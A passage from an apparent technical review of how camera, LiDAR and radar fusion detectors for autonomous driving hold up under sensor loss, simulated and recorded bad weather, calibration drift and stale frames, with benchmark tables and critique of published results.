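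A single label such as "LiDAR-dominant" hides a lot of variation within one scene. Cao and colleagues found that a traffic cone is nearly six times as likely as a truck to be detected by the camera alone. These camera-only detections are most common between 10 and 30 metres, a range that designers usually leave to LiDAR. Detecting objects behind the vehicle depends more on LiDAR than detecting those in front. These figures show which sensor holds the information, though a fusion model may not use it accordingly. Still, they suggest breaking down single-sensor tests by class, distance and direction, because a dirty camera that lowers overall mAP by one point may reduce accuracy much more in a lane marked out with cones.

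### Cameras and radar

When the second sensor is radar, the dependence reverses. Zhou and colleagues tested five camera-radar models on nuScenes, two that detect objects (CRN and RADIANT) and three that estimate depth. They altered one sensor's data at a time, applying eight perturbations to the images (seven kinds of blur and an extra lens that distorts the view) and three to the radar data (wrong distances, missing points and ghost points). They present these as attacks, though the blur could equally be accidental.

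Strong Gaussian blur cuts CRN from 47.3 to 35.3 mAP and RADIANT from 36.3 to 27.2. Removing 70% of the radar points lowers CRN only from 57.5 to 55.9 and RADIANT from 38.0 to 37.0. CRN still scores 53.0 mAP when the radar distances are wrong by 200%. Adding 10% ghost points slightly raises both detectors' scores, which suggests they rely little on radar.

The blur results are worse than they look, because Zhou and colleagues blurred only the front camera and left the other five clean. Under six of the seven kinds of blur, both detectors keep about 75% of their clean score at the strongest setting, barely less than at the medium setting. (Under the seventh, bilateral blur, they keep about 79% and their scores are still falling.) The most likely reason the scores level off under the other six is that the detectors have already lost almost everything the front camera provided, and the remaining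 score comes from the other five views. Yu and colleagues' results support this explanation, since the camera-only DETR3D keeps 74% of its score when its front camera is missing. If the two sets of results are comparable, the radar made up for almost none of the loss.

Depth estimation suffers more. Under the strongest Gaussian blur, the average error of one model, Cam&mmWave, rises from 2.0 to 10.5 metres, while losing 70% of the radar points adds only about 5 centimetres. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to how these models handle radar. The detectors generally propose objects from the image first and keep only the radar points that match a proposal. The models also give low weight to uncertain radar points. This filtering protects them from bad radar data, but it also stops them from using radar to detect an object that the camera has missed, a weakness TransFusion shares with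 the sensors' roles reversed.

The study has no camera-only baseline, so it can't show whether a detector with corrupted radar is still better than one with no radar. The clean scores also differ between experiments, with CRN scoring 47.3 mAP in the camera tests and 57.5 in the radar tests. The higher figure matches the nuScenes test-set score in *CRN* (2023), the paper that introduced the model, so the camera tests probably used a different version of the model or a different part of the data. It is safer to compare each corrupted score only with the clean score from the same experiment.

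CRN's own paper reports the missing baselines as average precision for detecting cars. Its designers switched off the camera or radar data for some or all of six directions around the vehicle.

| Directions lost | Camera data lost | Radar data lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| One | 62.4 | 64.3 |
| Three | 48.9 | 57.0 |
| All six | 12.8 | 43.8 |
| **Clean model using only the other sensor** | 30.6 (radar) | 49.4 (camera) |

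CRN passes both tests as long as half of either sensor's data remains, but fails when either sensor is missing entirely. Without radar, it scores 5.6 points lower than the camera-only detector BEVDepth, even though its designers randomly dropped radar points during training. Zhou and colleagues stopped at 70% of the radar points, where CRN still looked almost unaffected.

Results from night recordings, which involve no simulated damage, are more encouraging. The camera-only BEVDepth falls from 39.3 mAP by day to 16.8 at night, keeping 43% of its daytime score. CRN, which combines cameras and radar, falls from 55.1 to 30.4, keeping 55%. The LiDAR-only CenterPoint keeps 56%, although darkness doesn't affect LiDAR, so the night scenes must be harder for reasons other than light. Allowing for that, radar seems to have made up for most of what the cameras lost in the dark.

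## Testing in fog, rain and snow, where all sensors degrade together

Fog degrades every sensor, so a fair test compares a fusion model with each single-sensor model in the same fog. The two benchmarks by Dong and colleagues that allow this comparison give opposite results. On KITTI-C, the best LiDAR-only model beats fusion by about 35 points in simulated fog, whereas on nuScenes-C fusion beats LiDAR alone by about 10 points.

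### How weather changes images and point clouds

Fog reduces the contrast of a camera image. Light from a car crosses the fog once to reach the camera, while a laser pulse crosses it twice, so contrast falls with distance $R$ as $e^{-\zeta R}$, where $\zeta$ is the attenuation in the earlier formula for returned laser power, $e^{-2\zeta R}$. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which contrast falls to 5%, which is about $3/\zeta$.

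With 50 metres of visibility, $\zeta$ is 0.06 per metre. If fog weakens visible and infrared light about equally, a car 20 metres away keeps 30% of its contrast and returns 9% of the usual laser power. At 40 metres the figures are 9% and 0.8%. The camera and the LiDAR therefore tend to miss the same distant cars, and these correlated errors make a second sensor less useful.

Water droplets reflect some of the laser light straight back to the sensor, and this backscatter can produce false points close to the vehicle. Snowflakes do the same, and *S2R-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes them as adding heavy noise to the point cloud and obstructing the camera image. Rain leaves bright streaks in the image and weakens the laser echo. A wet road can act like a mirror and reflect the beam away from the sensor. Low sun causes glare and lens flare in the camera, and sunlight entering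 the LiDAR's detector adds noise to its measurements.

### Simulating the same weather for both sensors

Dong and colleagues simulate rain, snow and fog with physical models in the LiDAR point cloud and with image-editing software in the camera images. Visibility in the LiDAR fog ranges from about 600 metres down to 50. The foggy images use one of the software's five preset fog levels plus a grey layer of 10% to 50% opacity, and they are matched to the point clouds only by severity number.

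The grey layer that simulates fog fades near and far cars equally, whereas in real fog with 50 metres of visibility, a car at 20 metres would have more than three times the contrast of one at 40. The simulation of sunlight is even cruder. The software draws a sun 30 to 70 pixels wide on the image and adds random errors of about 2 metres to the positions of 1% to 5% of the LiDAR points.

A mismatch can bias the comparison, because worse weather in the images than in the point cloud harms the fusion model but not the LiDAR-only model. Beemelmanns and colleagues avoid this for fog by calculating the image fog from the LiDAR fog's parameters. Their snow simulation models flakes as opaque spheres and includes reflections from wet ground. Its snowfall reaches 70 millimetres an hour, while the heaviest snow in nuScenes-C is 7.29, presumably in the same unit.

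Wang and colleagues object that existing benchmarks leave out ice, droplets and snow on the sensors themselves, as well as cars covered in snow.

### Opposite results on KITTI-C and nuScenes-C

The table shows the weather results, averaged over five severities. They date from 2023.

| | Clean | Snow | Rain | Fog | Strong sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **KITTI-C (AP, cars)** | | | | | |
| PV-RCNN (LiDAR) | 84.39 | 52.35 | 51.58 | 79.47 | 79.91 |
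| PointPillars (LiDAR) | 78.41 | 36.47 | 36.18 | 64.28 | 62.28 |
| EPNet (fusion) | 82.72 | 34.58 | 36.27 | 44.35 | 69.65 |
| Focals Conv (fusion) | 85.88 | 34.77 | 41.30 | 44.55 | 80.97 |
| **nuScenes-C (mAP)** | | | | | |
| CenterPoint (LiDAR) | 59.28 | 55.90 | 56.08 | 43.78 | 54.20 |
| BEVFormer (cameras) | 41.65 | 5.73 | 24.97 | 32.76 | 41.68 |
| FUTR3D (fusion) | 64.17 | 52.73 | 58.40 | 53.19 | 57.70 |
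| TransFusion (fusion) | 66.38 | 63.30 | 65.35 | 53.67 | 55.14 |
| BEVFusion (fusion) | 68.45 | 62.84 | 66.13 | 54.10 | 64.42 |

The KITTI-C fog result holds whichever LiDAR-only model is the baseline, since all six in the benchmark beat both fusion models. The snow result depends more on the baseline. PV-RCNN leads Focals Conv by 18 points, but PointPillars leads Focals Conv by less than 2, and another LiDAR-only model, 3DSSD, scores only 27.12.

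On nuScenes-C, BEVFusion scores higher than CenterPoint in all four kinds of weather, and in fog it loses a smaller share of its clean score (21%, compared with 26% for CenterPoint). Some of its lead comes from a better LiDAR network, as in the earlier comparisons. FUTR3D, the fusion model that relies most on its cameras, scores lower than CenterPoint in snow.

Newer fusion systems do much better in simulated fog. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* reports 63.9 mAP in heavy fog on its own benchmark. *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* lists 67.9 on nuScenes-C both for BEVFusion with a small correction module added after fusion and for MoME, which sends each object query to a decoder suited to the sensors that still work. The LiDAR-only baseline in that table is still CenterPoint, at 43.8, so the table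 doesn't show how much of the improvement a modern LiDAR-only detector would also achieve.

### Rain in the training data

Dong and colleagues suggest that the nuScenes models are less affected by rain because their training data include it, whereas KITTI was recorded in dry weather. The losses are consistent with this: simulated rain lowers the score of CenterPoint, a nuScenes model, by 5% and that of PV-RCNN, a KITTI model, by 39%.

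The Waymo-C results don't fit this explanation. Waymo's recordings also include rain, but simulated rain lowers the score of the LiDAR-only model PointPillars from 59.1 to 34.9, and that of the fusion model TransFusion from 60.2 to 37.2. In simulated fog, both score less than 1. The part of the Waymo data used for training may have contained little rain, but the explanation is clearly incomplete.

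Scoring may explain some of the difference. KITTI and Waymo match boxes by overlap, while nuScenes matches them by the distance between their centres, so a box that noisy points have shifted sideways is more likely to count as a miss on KITTI and Waymo. The snow results are also harder to compare because nuScenes-C uses a different LiDAR snow simulator from the other two benchmarks.

Rain in the training data should help LiDAR-only and fusion models alike, so it can explain why every model loses more on KITTI-C, but not why fusion models lose the most.

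### Two corrupted inputs

Dong and colleagues offer a second explanation for the fog result: a fusion model has two inputs that bad weather can degrade, while a LiDAR-only model has one. To test this, they added noise to the images and point clouds of Focals Conv at the same time. Its accuracy dropped further than with noise in one sensor and fell below that of LiDAR-only models, which camera noise can't affect. A second bad input can therefore make fusion the worse choice, but random noise differs from fog, so the experiment doesn't show that this happened in the fog test.

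*Improving Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model against Weather Corruption* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) provides the missing test by applying simulated weather to KITTI images and point clouds separately, then together. In heavy fog, Focals Conv fell from 85.5 AP to 72.4 when only the LiDAR data were foggy, to 61.5 when only the images were, and to 46.7 when both were. Foggy images did more harm than foggy point clouds, and even light fog in the images lowered the score to 61.6. With foggy images and a clean point cloud, Focals Conv scored far below the 79.5 that PV-RCNN, which uses only LiDAR, averages with a foggy point cloud. The second explanation therefore holds for this model, because its camera input lowers its accuracy in fog.

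The heavy-weather results in *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* allow the same separation for nuScenes models. The table shows how much mAP each model loses.

| | Weather in LiDAR data only | Weather in images only | Weather in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion, fog | 5.2 | 2.6 | 9.6 |
| TransFusion, fog | 7.9 | 2.8 | 9.3 |
| FUTR3D, fog | 6.8 | 2.8 | 7.8 |
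| BEVFusion, snow | 3.7 | 5.5 | 12.1 |
| TransFusion, snow | 5.8 | 4.3 | 11.4 |
| FUTR3D, snow | 6.0 | 24.0 | 34.9 |

In snow, all seven models in the paper lose more performance when both sensors are affected than the sum of their losses when each sensor is affected alone. One would expect this if each sensor had been compensating for the other. In fog, only three models show this larger combined loss. Adding up the losses from single-sensor tests can therefore underestimate the total loss in snow, so a test plan needs to include both sensors failing at once.

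### Four fusion types and adjustable weights

Huang and colleagues compared four ways of combining sensor data. VirConv turns the image into extra 3D points, called virtual points, and adds them to the point cloud. Focals Conv combines features in voxels, which are small boxes of 3D space. VFF spreads image features along the camera's lines of sight, and 3D-CVF combines features in a bird's-eye-view (BEV) grid.

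They also changed how each model weights its sensors. The original models mostly just add the two sets of features. In the first modified version, a small network looks at the features $F_L$ and $F_C$ from the LiDAR and camera and calculates a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 for each input:

$$F = wF_L + (1-w)F_C$$

The second version uses attention to combine the features. The table gives AP for cars at the moderate difficulty level, averaged over light and heavy fog, rain, snow and sunlight.

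| | VirConv | Focals Conv | VFF | 3D-CVF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 87.9 | 85.5 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| Weather in LiDAR data only | 81.1 | 71.5 | 66.6 | 61.7 |
| Weather in images only | 84.1 | 70.0 | 81.1 | 77.2 |
| Weather in both | 69.2 | 51.5 | 62.3 | 60.7 |
| Both, with adjustable weights | 71.1 | 55.4 | 63.7 | 66.1 |
| Both, with attention | 70.4 | 54.0 | 65.7 | 67.1 |

VirConv does best, but much of its lead comes from other parts of the model. When Huang and colleagues gave all four types the same backbone, the virtual-point version scored 65.5 and the BEV version 64.8.

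The study has no LiDAR-only model. PV-RCNN's KITTI-C scores are a rough substitute, although they average five severity levels and the study's scores average two. VirConv scores about 57 in snow and 59 in rain, compared with 52 for PV-RCNN in both. In fog the two are nearly level, at 78 and 79. The unfavourable KITTI-C result for fusion may therefore reflect the designs of EPNet and Focals Conv, which both attach image features to LiDAR data early, more than fusion in general.

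Adjustable weights improve all four models by 1.4 to 5.3 points, and attention improves them by 1.1 to 6.3. 3D-CVF gains the most, partly because the model is better overall, since its score on clean data also rises by almost 4 points. The learned weights shift in sensible directions, with all four models moving towards the camera in snow and towards the LiDAR in strong sunlight. In fog, Focals Conv shifts towards the LiDAR, as it should if foggy images reduce its accuracy most.

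But Focals Conv still scores 30 points below its score on clean data. This is consistent with the averaging example, in which choosing new weights would help little when both sensors get worse together, because neither has much good information left.

### Do the rankings hold in recorded weather?

Driving data recorded in bad weather is scarce. Seeing Through Fog, a dataset published in 2020, was an early attempt to supply it. Dong and colleagues point out that such datasets come from different cities, vehicles and sensors than the large training sets, so a low score on them may have little to do with the weather. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) encouraged the use of simulation. It found that image detectors that improved on simulated corruptions also became more robust to real rain, snow and fog, though this finding was about cameras, not fusion.

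nuScenes contains enough real rain for a direct check. Dong and colleagues scored their models separately on its sunny and rainy recordings.

| mAP | Sunny | Real rain | Simulated rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars (LiDAR) | 27.6 | 27.1 | 27.7 |
| CenterPoint (LiDAR) | 56.0 | 54.2 | 56.1 |
| BEVFormer (cameras) | 41.0 | 44.0 | 25.0 |
| FUTR3D (fusion) | 63.7 | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| BEVFusion (fusion) | 67.2 | 68.7 | 66.1 |

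Fusion beats LiDAR alone in real rain as well as in simulated rain, and by more. The camera results are a different matter. BEVFormer scores below PointPillars in simulated rain but far above it in real rain, so the simulation is too harsh on images, at least compared with the rain in nuScenes. (Some models score higher in rain than in sun, probably because the rainy scenes have different traffic.)

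Results from snow and fog recorded around Beijing are less favourable to both fusion and simulation. Wang and colleagues drove with a camera, an 80-beam LiDAR and two 4D radars in the winter of 2023–24. They trained three detectors on clean recordings, then tested them on recorded bad weather and several simulations of it. The table gives AP for cars of moderate difficulty. For the simulated rows, the weather was generated with Dong and colleagues' method.

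| | Light snow | Moderate snow | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recorded** | | | |
| PointPillars (LiDAR) | 54.1 | 58.2 | 37.6 |
| SMOKE (camera) | 25.2 | 9.1 | 7.9 |
| Focals Conv (fusion) | 44.2 | 59.6 | 37.6 |
| **Simulated** | | | |
| PointPillars (LiDAR) | 25.6 | 22.7 | 24.4 |
| SMOKE (camera) | 21.8 | 15.4 | 29.9 |
| Focals Conv (fusion) | 28.1 | 26.0 | 25.6 |

In simulation, fusion scores higher than LiDAR alone in all three columns. In recorded weather, it scores 10 points lower in light snow and 1 point higher in moderate snow. The two models' fog scores are identical to two decimal places in both 3D and bird's-eye view. This looks like a copying error, so the scores shouldn't count as a tie.

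Simulated fog also degrades camera detection far less than real fog does. SMOKE scores 29.9 in the simulated fog and 7.9 in real fog, and two other ways of simulating foggy images give 22.7 and 30.6. For LiDAR, real weather does less harm than simulated weather. The recorded and simulated frames come from different drives, so these gaps are only indicative. Still, a ranking from simulated snow is weak evidence of how a car will perform in real snow. A buyer would learn more from running the fusion model and its LiDAR-only version on the same few hours of recordings from the car's own sensors.

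### Adding a camera to LiDAR and radar

The strongest recent evidence on what a camera contributes in real bad weather comes from K-Radar, a dataset with camera, LiDAR and 4D radar recordings. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, sorted K-Radar's 58 sequences by how much of the camera image was obstructed. The image was unobstructed in 21 sequences, partly hidden by snow or rain in 28, and completely hidden by the weather in 9. Simulations that only add streaks or haze to an image do not reproduce this last case.

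Park and colleagues added a camera to two existing LiDAR-radar detectors, 3D-LRF and L4DR. The camera improved accuracy in normal weather, but in bad weather it helped little or made the results worse. Letting the network learn a map of which parts of the image to trust wasn't a reliable fix, and in their tests it could lower accuracy. The only training signal for such a map is whether the final detections are right.

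Their own method trains the map directly. A network first learns from the clean and fully hidden images how well camera features agree with the LiDAR and radar features at the same place. Its agreement scores are then used to label each part of the image, including in partly hidden images. A second, small network trained on these labels predicts a reliability $R$ between 0 and 1 from the image alone. The detector multiplies each camera feature by $0.2 + 0.8R$, so a patch covered by snow keeps a fifth of its influence. The method improves on the LiDAR-radar detectors by up to 7.4 AP for 3D boxes.

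That is a best case, and the training and test data came from the same dataset. But it suggests that a camera can be useful in a snowstorm if the model can identify which parts of the image to ignore. Huang and colleagues' method can't do this because it assigns a single weight to the whole input.

### What radar and gated cameras add

Radar passes through fog that stops light, so its failures should overlap less with those of the other sensors. But in Wang and colleagues' recorded fog, PointPillars scored 37.6 with LiDAR data and only 9.0 and 2.7 with data from the two radars. The gap was smaller in moderate snow, where the better radar scored 44.1 and LiDAR 58.2. Park and colleagues report that severe weather thins out both radar and LiDAR returns, often leaving only a few points on an object. Smith and colleagues likewise found that radar signals weaken outdoors in rain. Radar is therefore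 better suited to confirming or supplementing LiDAR detections than to replacing them.

A gated camera sends out a flash of near-infrared light and opens its shutter after a short delay. Light scattered back by fog just in front of the car arrives before the shutter opens, so it doesn't wash out the picture. *SAMFusion* (2025) combines such a camera with an ordinary colour camera, LiDAR and radar. It also uses several sensors to propose candidate objects according to distance, which avoids TransFusion's weakness of relying on LiDAR alone for this step.

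Gating removes the backscatter but not the attenuation. A gated camera's flash still crosses the fog twice, as a LiDAR's laser pulse does, so both sensors will miss a distant car when the fog is thick enough.

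## Testing calibration and timing errors between sensors

Misalignment between sensors can make a fusion model fail even in clear weather with both sensors working perfectly. Published results vary on how large this drawback of fusion is. Calibration errors roughly halve the accuracy of two detectors on KITTI-C but barely affect three others on nuScenes-C.

### How calibration drifts and clocks fail

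The extrinsic calibration between a camera and a LiDAR consists of three rotations and three translations (*A Computationally Aware Multi Objective Framework for Camera LiDAR Calibration*, 2025). Engineers often calibrate by hand (Song, Jia and colleagues, *GraphBEV++*, 2026), and the model then treats the result as constant. On a real car, the calibration changes. Narayanan and colleagues list thermal expansion, vibration and stress on the mountings as causes. Yu and colleagues add that the errors build up with mileage, and that bumps move the cameras constantly, so recalibrating while driving can't remove the problem. Dong and colleagues point out that the sensors used to collect the ONCE driving dataset needed recalibration almost every day.

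The car's computer gives every image and point cloud a time stamp and uses the stamps to pair them. The pairing goes wrong if the clocks disagree, or if one sensor's data arrive late because a cable lacks bandwidth. Some mismatch exists even in a healthy system. For example, the nuScenes LiDAR takes 50 milliseconds to turn once, so the first and last points of a scan come from different moments.

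### How far an error moves an object

A rotation error of $\theta$ displaces a point at distance $R$ by $R\tan\theta$, and a delay of $\Delta t$ displaces an object moving at speed $v$ by $v\,\Delta t$. The table compares some typical errors with the size of a car (3.9 metres long and 1.6 metres wide, the template RoboDistill uses on KITTI) and with the 0.3-metre BEV cells of GraphBEV++.

| Error | Displacement | Compared with a car | BEV cells |
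|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5° at 50 m | 0.44 m | a quarter of its width | 1.5 |
| 1° at 50 m | 0.87 m | half its width | 3 |
| 5° at 50 m | 4.4 m | nearly three widths | 15 |
| 50 ms at 15 m/s | 0.75 m | a fifth of its length | 2.5 |
| 0.5 s at 15 m/s | 7.5 m | nearly two lengths | 25 |

Rotation errors matter most for small, distant objects. At 50 metres, a one-degree error still gives some of a car's points image features from the car, but it gives a pedestrian's points the features of whatever is beside the pedestrian. Position errors matter much less because a camera that slips by a centimetre shifts everything by only about a centimetre.

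Delays also affect stationary objects. If the car is driving at 15 m/s and its software doesn't correct for that movement, a half-second-old point cloud puts every parked car 7.5 metres out of place. At that speed, the data must be less than 20 milliseconds old to keep the displacement within one BEV cell.

### Conflicting results for calibration errors

All three benchmarks in the next table add random errors to the calibration and leave the images and point clouds unchanged. The BEVFusion in nuScenes-R is the one by Liang, Xie and colleagues.

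| | Clean | Misaligned | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **KITTI-C (AP, cars)** | | | |
| EPNet | 82.72 | 35.14 | 47.6 |
| Focals Conv | 85.88 | 43.01 | 42.9 |
| **nuScenes-C (mAP)** | | | |
| FUTR3D | 64.17 | 63.77 | 0.4 |
| TransFusion | 66.38 | 66.22 | 0.2 |
| BEVFusion | 68.45 | 68.39 | 0.1 |
| **nuScenes-R (mAP)** | | | |
| PointAugmenting | 46.9 | 43.6 | 3.3 |
| MVX-Net | 61.0 | 50.8 | 10.2 |
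| TransFusion | 66.9 | 66.5 | 0.4 |
| BEVFusion | 67.9 | 67.4 | 0.5 |

The published settings are the same for KITTI-C and nuScenes-C, so larger injected errors in KITTI-C do not appear to explain the difference. Both add noise of 0.02 to 0.10 to the rotation matrix, or roughly 1.1° to 5.7°, and a few thousandths to the translation. Yu and colleagues use a similar range in nuScenes-R, turning each camera by 1° to 5° and moving it by 0.5 to 1 centimetre.

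The nuScenes-C results are hard to believe at those settings. FUTR3D relies heavily on its cameras and loses 9 points when the images are noisy, so taking image features from several degrees away should lower its score by more than 0.4 points. Song, Jia and colleagues report that BEVFusion drops from 68.5 to 60.8 mAP under what they describe as the same noise. Their own method looks better when BEVFusion does badly, so this isn't neutral evidence, but 60.8 fits the geometry better than 68.39. Much of the intended error probably never reached the models in the original test. Anyone repeating the test should check this, because BEVFusion can compute its grid assignments in advance, and stored assignments don't update when the matrix changes.

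The KITTI-C losses may overstate the harm from calibration errors. Random noise in the images lowers Focals Conv's score only to 80.97, so misplaced image features would have to do far more damage than very noisy ones. That is possible, since a clear picture of the wrong object can mislead a detector more than a blurry picture of the right one. But KITTI stores its labels in camera coordinates, so if the test software used the noisy calibration to convert the predicted boxes, it would have moved every box, including correct ones. Running a LiDAR-only detector through the same software would show whether this happened, but Dong and colleagues don't report that result.

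The nuScenes-R results are easier to interpret because the same test was run on all four detectors. MVX-Net and PointAugmenting use the calibration to attach image features to LiDAR data, and they lose the most accuracy. MVX-Net ends up 6 points below the LiDAR-only CenterPoint, so its cameras are now making it less accurate. TransFusion searches for image features around a predicted box, which should help, but it also has little to lose because its cameras add little accuracy to begin with.

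### Which sensor has moved?

Which sensor is out of place matters more to a fusion detector than the size of the mismatch between the sensors, but the mismatch alone doesn't show which one it is. *FlowCalib* (Tahiraj, Wittal and Lienkamp, 2026) tested four fusion detectors from the nuScenes leaderboard with the LiDAR turned by 3°, and then with the camera turned by 3° the other way, which produces the same error between the sensors. The detectors lost much of their accuracy when the LiDAR was turned, but very little when the camera was.

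These fusion detectors take their positions from the LiDAR, so when it is off by 3°, a box 50 metres away lands 2.6 metres to the side. That is outside three of the four distance limits that nuScenes uses for mAP. A LiDAR-only detector would make the same error, so fusion does not cause most of this loss in mAP. Calibration errors can also affect models that use only one type of sensor. The camera-only DETR3D combines six cameras, and its mAP in nuScenes-R falls from 34.9 to 24.2 when their calibration is wrong.

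The same distinction may explain the large losses in MultiCorrupt. Beemelmanns and colleagues rotate the sensors by 1°, 2° or 3° and affect only 20%, 40% or 60% of the data, which looks milder than nuScenes-R. Yet in tests by Essl and colleagues, BEVFusion's NDS falls from 70.3 to 58.4, 49.4 and 42.4 at the three levels. The lowest level affects only a fifth of the data but lowers the score by 17%, and one degree of rotation between the sensors is very unlikely to cause a loss that large. MultiCorrupt also shifts the sensors sideways, by an amount its settings table doesn't list, and the benchmark may well be moving the point cloud away from the true boxes.

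These tests are also harsher than ordinary driving. Narayanan and colleagues describe 0.5° of drift as realistic in the field. With that much drift, their detector MambaFusion keeps 96.7% of its clean NDS without its alignment module.

### Stale data from one sensor

Yu and colleagues test timing errors by repeating one sensor's previous frame in half of all frames while the other sensor keeps updating. The table shows the mean average precision (mAP).

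| | Clean | LiDAR stuck | Cameras stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint (LiDAR only) | 56.8 | 26.1 | – |
| DETR3D (cameras only) | 34.9 | – | 17.3 |
| PointAugmenting | 46.9 | 25.3 | 42.1 |
| MVX-Net | 61.0 | 35.2 | 48.3 |
| TransFusion | 66.9 | 33.4 | 65.9 |
| BEVFusion | 67.9 | 34.4 | 66.2 |

TransFusion lost 33.5 points when LiDAR frames were stuck and 1 point when camera frames were stuck. But both single-sensor models also lost about half their score when their own sensor was stuck, so much of the damage from old data would occur even without fusion.

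Fusion should let a model rely on the sensor that still works, but these models mostly fail to do so. With the LiDAR stuck in half the frames, TransFusion and BEVFusion score slightly below DETR3D with clean cameras, even though they have perfect data from both sensors in the other half. Their scores also fall by half, so the stale frames must be contributing almost nothing.

Yu and colleagues found that scores fall linearly as the share of stuck frames rises. In MSC-Bench, however, Liu and colleagues found that detector performance holds steady at the first two levels of temporal misalignment and then drops sharply at the third. A test at one mild level could therefore miss the drop.

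On nuScenes-C, temporal misalignment lowers BEVFusion from 68.45 to 49.02 mAP, TransFusion from 66.38 to 43.65 and FUTR3D from 64.17 to 51.43. TransFusion, which depends most on LiDAR, loses the most, and FUTR3D the least, so stale LiDAR data probably cause most of the damage here too. The sensors stick for 2 to 10 frames. That is 0.1 to 0.5 seconds if the frames are LiDAR scans, taken 20 times a second, or 1 to 5 seconds if they are nuScenes' labelled frames, which are half a second apart. Even a 1-second delay would put a car moving at 15 m/s 15 metres out of place.

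### Learning to realign the features

GraphBEV++ corrects misalignment in two stages. When a model projects LiDAR points into the image to estimate depth, a small calibration error can give a pixel on a cyclist the depth of the wall behind. GraphBEV++ therefore also gives the network the depths of several neighbouring projected points, and the network learns which to use. It uses more neighbours for distant points, where the same rotation error causes a larger displacement. The second stage works on the BEV grid. It shifts the camera features by random amounts and trains a small network to predict offsets that undo the shift's effect on the fused result.

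| mAP on nuScenes | Clean | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 68.5 | 60.8 |
| SparseFusion | 70.4 | 64.7 |
| GraphBEV (2024) | 70.1 | 69.1 |
| GraphBEV++ (2026) | 70.7 | 69.3 |

The LiDAR-only version of TransFusion scores 65.1 in the same paper. With misaligned sensors, BEVFusion and SparseFusion therefore do worse than a detector with no camera, while GraphBEV++ still scores about 4 points higher than it. GraphBEV++ also works with radar. Under the same kind of noise, the camera-radar detector HVDetFusion drops from 45.1 to 40.1 mAP, while the GraphBEV++ version drops only from 45.9 to 45.0. Almost all of the gain over the 2024 version is in accuracy on clean data, so the older method had already dealt with most of the misalignment problem.

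Narayanan and colleagues tested learned alignment in MambaFusion by rotating only the cameras. At 0.5°, the model keeps 98.1% of its clean NDS with the alignment module and 96.7% without it. At 2°, the version with the module leads by 6.5 NDS points. It leads by 1.6 points with perfect calibration, so about 4.9 points of the lead at 2° come from better tolerance of the rotation.

In a simpler remedy, Park and colleagues compare each LiDAR-radar feature with every image feature in a small window around its projected position and keep the best match. This adds nothing for the network to learn, but the window has to reach as far as the error in every direction. If a 704-pixel image covers 70°, an error of one degree shifts the projection by about 10 pixels, or a little more than one of BEVFusion's camera cells, and a window of 3 × 3 cells just about covers it. An error of five degrees would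 need about 13 × 13 cells, and the best match in a window that large may easily belong to another object.

Using attention doesn't guarantee that a fusion model will tolerate misalignment. In Essl and colleagues' tests, the attention version of BEVFusion scored slightly below the original at all three levels of spatial misalignment.

Newer detectors also do better on Dong and colleagues' benchmark without a dedicated alignment step. RoboDistill, which builds on Focals Conv for KITTI, scores 75.43 on the misalignment row of KITTI-C, compared with 43.01 for Focals Conv. The LiDAR-only PV-RCNN, which needs no camera calibration, still scores higher, at 84.39.

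### Recalibrating while driving

Online calibration re-estimates the six numbers while the system is running. *CLIFE* (2026) does this without calibration targets, by matching objects that the camera and the LiDAR both detect. It was built for fixed roadside units, where the mount drifts slowly and the view of the road stays the same, so success there is weak evidence that it would work on a vibrating car.

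Tahiraj and colleagues raise a more basic objection. Developers usually train these systems to undo errors added to the LiDAR's position. If the camera has moved instead, the system adjusts the LiDAR's correct position to match the camera's, so the two sensors agree but both give the wrong location for the road.

FlowCalib analyses how fixed objects appear to move to test whether the LiDAR is misaligned. When a car drives 10 metres straight ahead, a lamp post should come 10 metres closer without moving sideways. If the LiDAR is turned by 1°, the post also seems to drift 17 centimetres to the side. A neural network learns to recognise this drift from examples with errors of 0.5° to 5°. The method needs no second sensor. However, the researchers first removed moving objects using the dataset's labels, and a car on the road would have to identify them from its own detections.

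### Handling stale frames

Realigning features in space doesn't solve timing errors. A calibration error moves the whole scene by one transformation, whereas a delay moves each object according to its own speed. *Timealign* (2024) tested GraphBEV with the LiDAR one frame behind, and its accuracy clearly fell for all four reported object types. Timealign instead predicts the current LiDAR features from earlier frames, which made detection more robust to the same delay. An older approach is to train the detector to handle position errors. *Leveraging Uncertainties for Deep Multi-modal Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020) used a sampling method during training that improved results on KITTI by up to nearly 20 AP when the point cloud was randomly shifted to imitate a delay.

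The simplest remedy is to reject a stale frame and use a single-sensor model until new data arrive. Yu and colleagues' results give a rough estimate of the benefit if mAP is treated as an average over good and stale frames. With half the LiDAR frames stuck, TransFusion scores 33.4, and switching to DETR3D for those frames would raise this to about $(66.9 + 34.9)/2 = 51$. For stuck cameras, switching from MVX-Net to CenterPoint would raise the score from 48.3 to about 59. The same switch would lower TransFusion's score from 65.9 to about 62, because TransFusion with stale images still outscores CenterPoint.

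The switch depends on detecting the problem. A time stamp reveals late data, but a faulty computer may put a new stamp on an old frame. Comparing consecutive frames catches this. Sensor noise never repeats exactly, so two identical point clouds in a row mean that the stream has frozen.

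## Deciding whether to add a depth input

A depth map can protect a model against a corruption only if the corruption doesn't also spoil the depth. Depth is therefore a poor backup for the sensor it comes from, whether it is estimated from camera images or projected from LiDAR points. Most of the favourable published results use a simulator's perfect depth instead.

### Depth estimated from camera images

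*GeomPrompt* (Jaganathan and Vela, 2026) compares measured and estimated depth directly, although on indoor photographs. It uses two trained segmentation models that expect a colour image and a depth map, and changes only the depth map, not the models. The scores are mIoU.

| Depth supplied | DFormer | GeminiFusion |
|---|---|---|
| Measured by a sensor | 51.2 | 52.7 |
| Estimated by Depth Anything V2 (relative depth) | 44.0 | 47.7 |
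| Estimated by Depth Anything V2 (in metres) | 47.5 | 44.5 |
| Estimated by Metric3Dv2 | 46.6 | 46.6 |
| None (all zeros) | 41.7 | 43.4 |

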